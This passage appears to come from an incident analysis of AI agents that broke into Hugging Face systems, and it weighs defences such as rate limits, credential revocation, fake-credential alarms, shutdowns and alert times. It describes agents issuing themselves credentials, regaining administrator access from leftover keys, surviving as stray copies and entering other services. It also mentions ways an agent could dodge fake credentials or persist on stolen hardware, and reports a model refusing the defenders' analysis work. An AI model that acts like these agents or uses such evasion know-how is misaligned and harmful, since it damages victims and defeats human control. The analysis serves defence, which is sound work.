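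A rate limit would probably have done little to contain the agents. On 11 July, the busiest day, noze's figures show 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds, so a limit of one new address a second would rarely have applied. A limit on traffic to OpenAI's shared service might have hidden the problem, because the agents' heavy use caused the outage that led staff to investigate. That limit would have needed an alarm for any machine that kept reaching it.

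Revoking a credential takes effect immediately but disables only that credential. In July, some of the agents obtained keys that let them issue themselves valid credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found such key material in files left from the earlier activity and regained administrator access. Defenders therefore have to replace both the credentials and the keys used to issue them, which interrupts everyone who relies on them.

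### Fake credentials as an alarm

Lee recommends scattering fake credentials and systems around a network. No legitimate user has a reason to touch them, so an alarm is very likely to be real. The method also turns an agent's thoroughness against it. Suppose that an agent finds 100 credentials, five of them fake, and tries 20 at random. The chance that it avoids every fake is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 32%,

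so defenders have a 68% chance of catching it. If it tries 50, the chance rises to 97%.

Rewriting its code doesn't help an agent avoid fake credentials. It would have to learn to recognise them, or slow itself down by trying fewer credentials. Lee says agents cannot easily tell real credentials from fake ones, but this could change as models improve. The main drawback is upkeep, because staff must keep the fakes convincing and make sure nobody uses one by accident.

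### What an agent always needs

An agent that changes itself still needs a machine to run its model, network access to reach other machines, and usually credentials to enter them. The events of 12 July support cutting off these resources. Whatever stopped the agents' runs that night removed all the attack's coordinators at once, regardless of what they had learned or which tools they had built. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although METR thinks this was partly because the attack had not produced what the agents were trying to get.

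OpenAI could also shut its models down for good because it owned the weights and controlled the computers. No company could do that if an attacker ran an open-weight model on stolen hardware. The Toronto worm's design relied on this, although its main experiment did not test it. Defenders would have to find each machine separately. If an agent had copies on 20 machines and defenders had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

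Even a model's owner can miss a copy. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research models, but six days later it found another version still in use.

Someone must also identify an agent's provider before that provider can be asked to stop it. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it could not tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model or an open-weight one. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

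Restrictions on commercial models can hinder defenders too. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, first tried to analyse it with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need one. Without capable open-weight models, attackers would be easier to switch off, but this investigation would have been slower.

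Hugging Face's own measures (closing the flaws, revoking credentials and cutting network access) would have worked equally well against an open-weight model on stolen machines, because they did not depend on who ran the model. But they protected only Hugging Face. Forlini reports that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services, and each of those services or account holders would have had to act separately. Local controls are therefore the more dependable defence for a single organisation, but of these measures, only control over the model or its hardware protects every target at once.

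Both depend on someone acting in time. The agents went from their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. Some of those pauses will interrupt harmless experiments. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had judged an interruption unnecessary.
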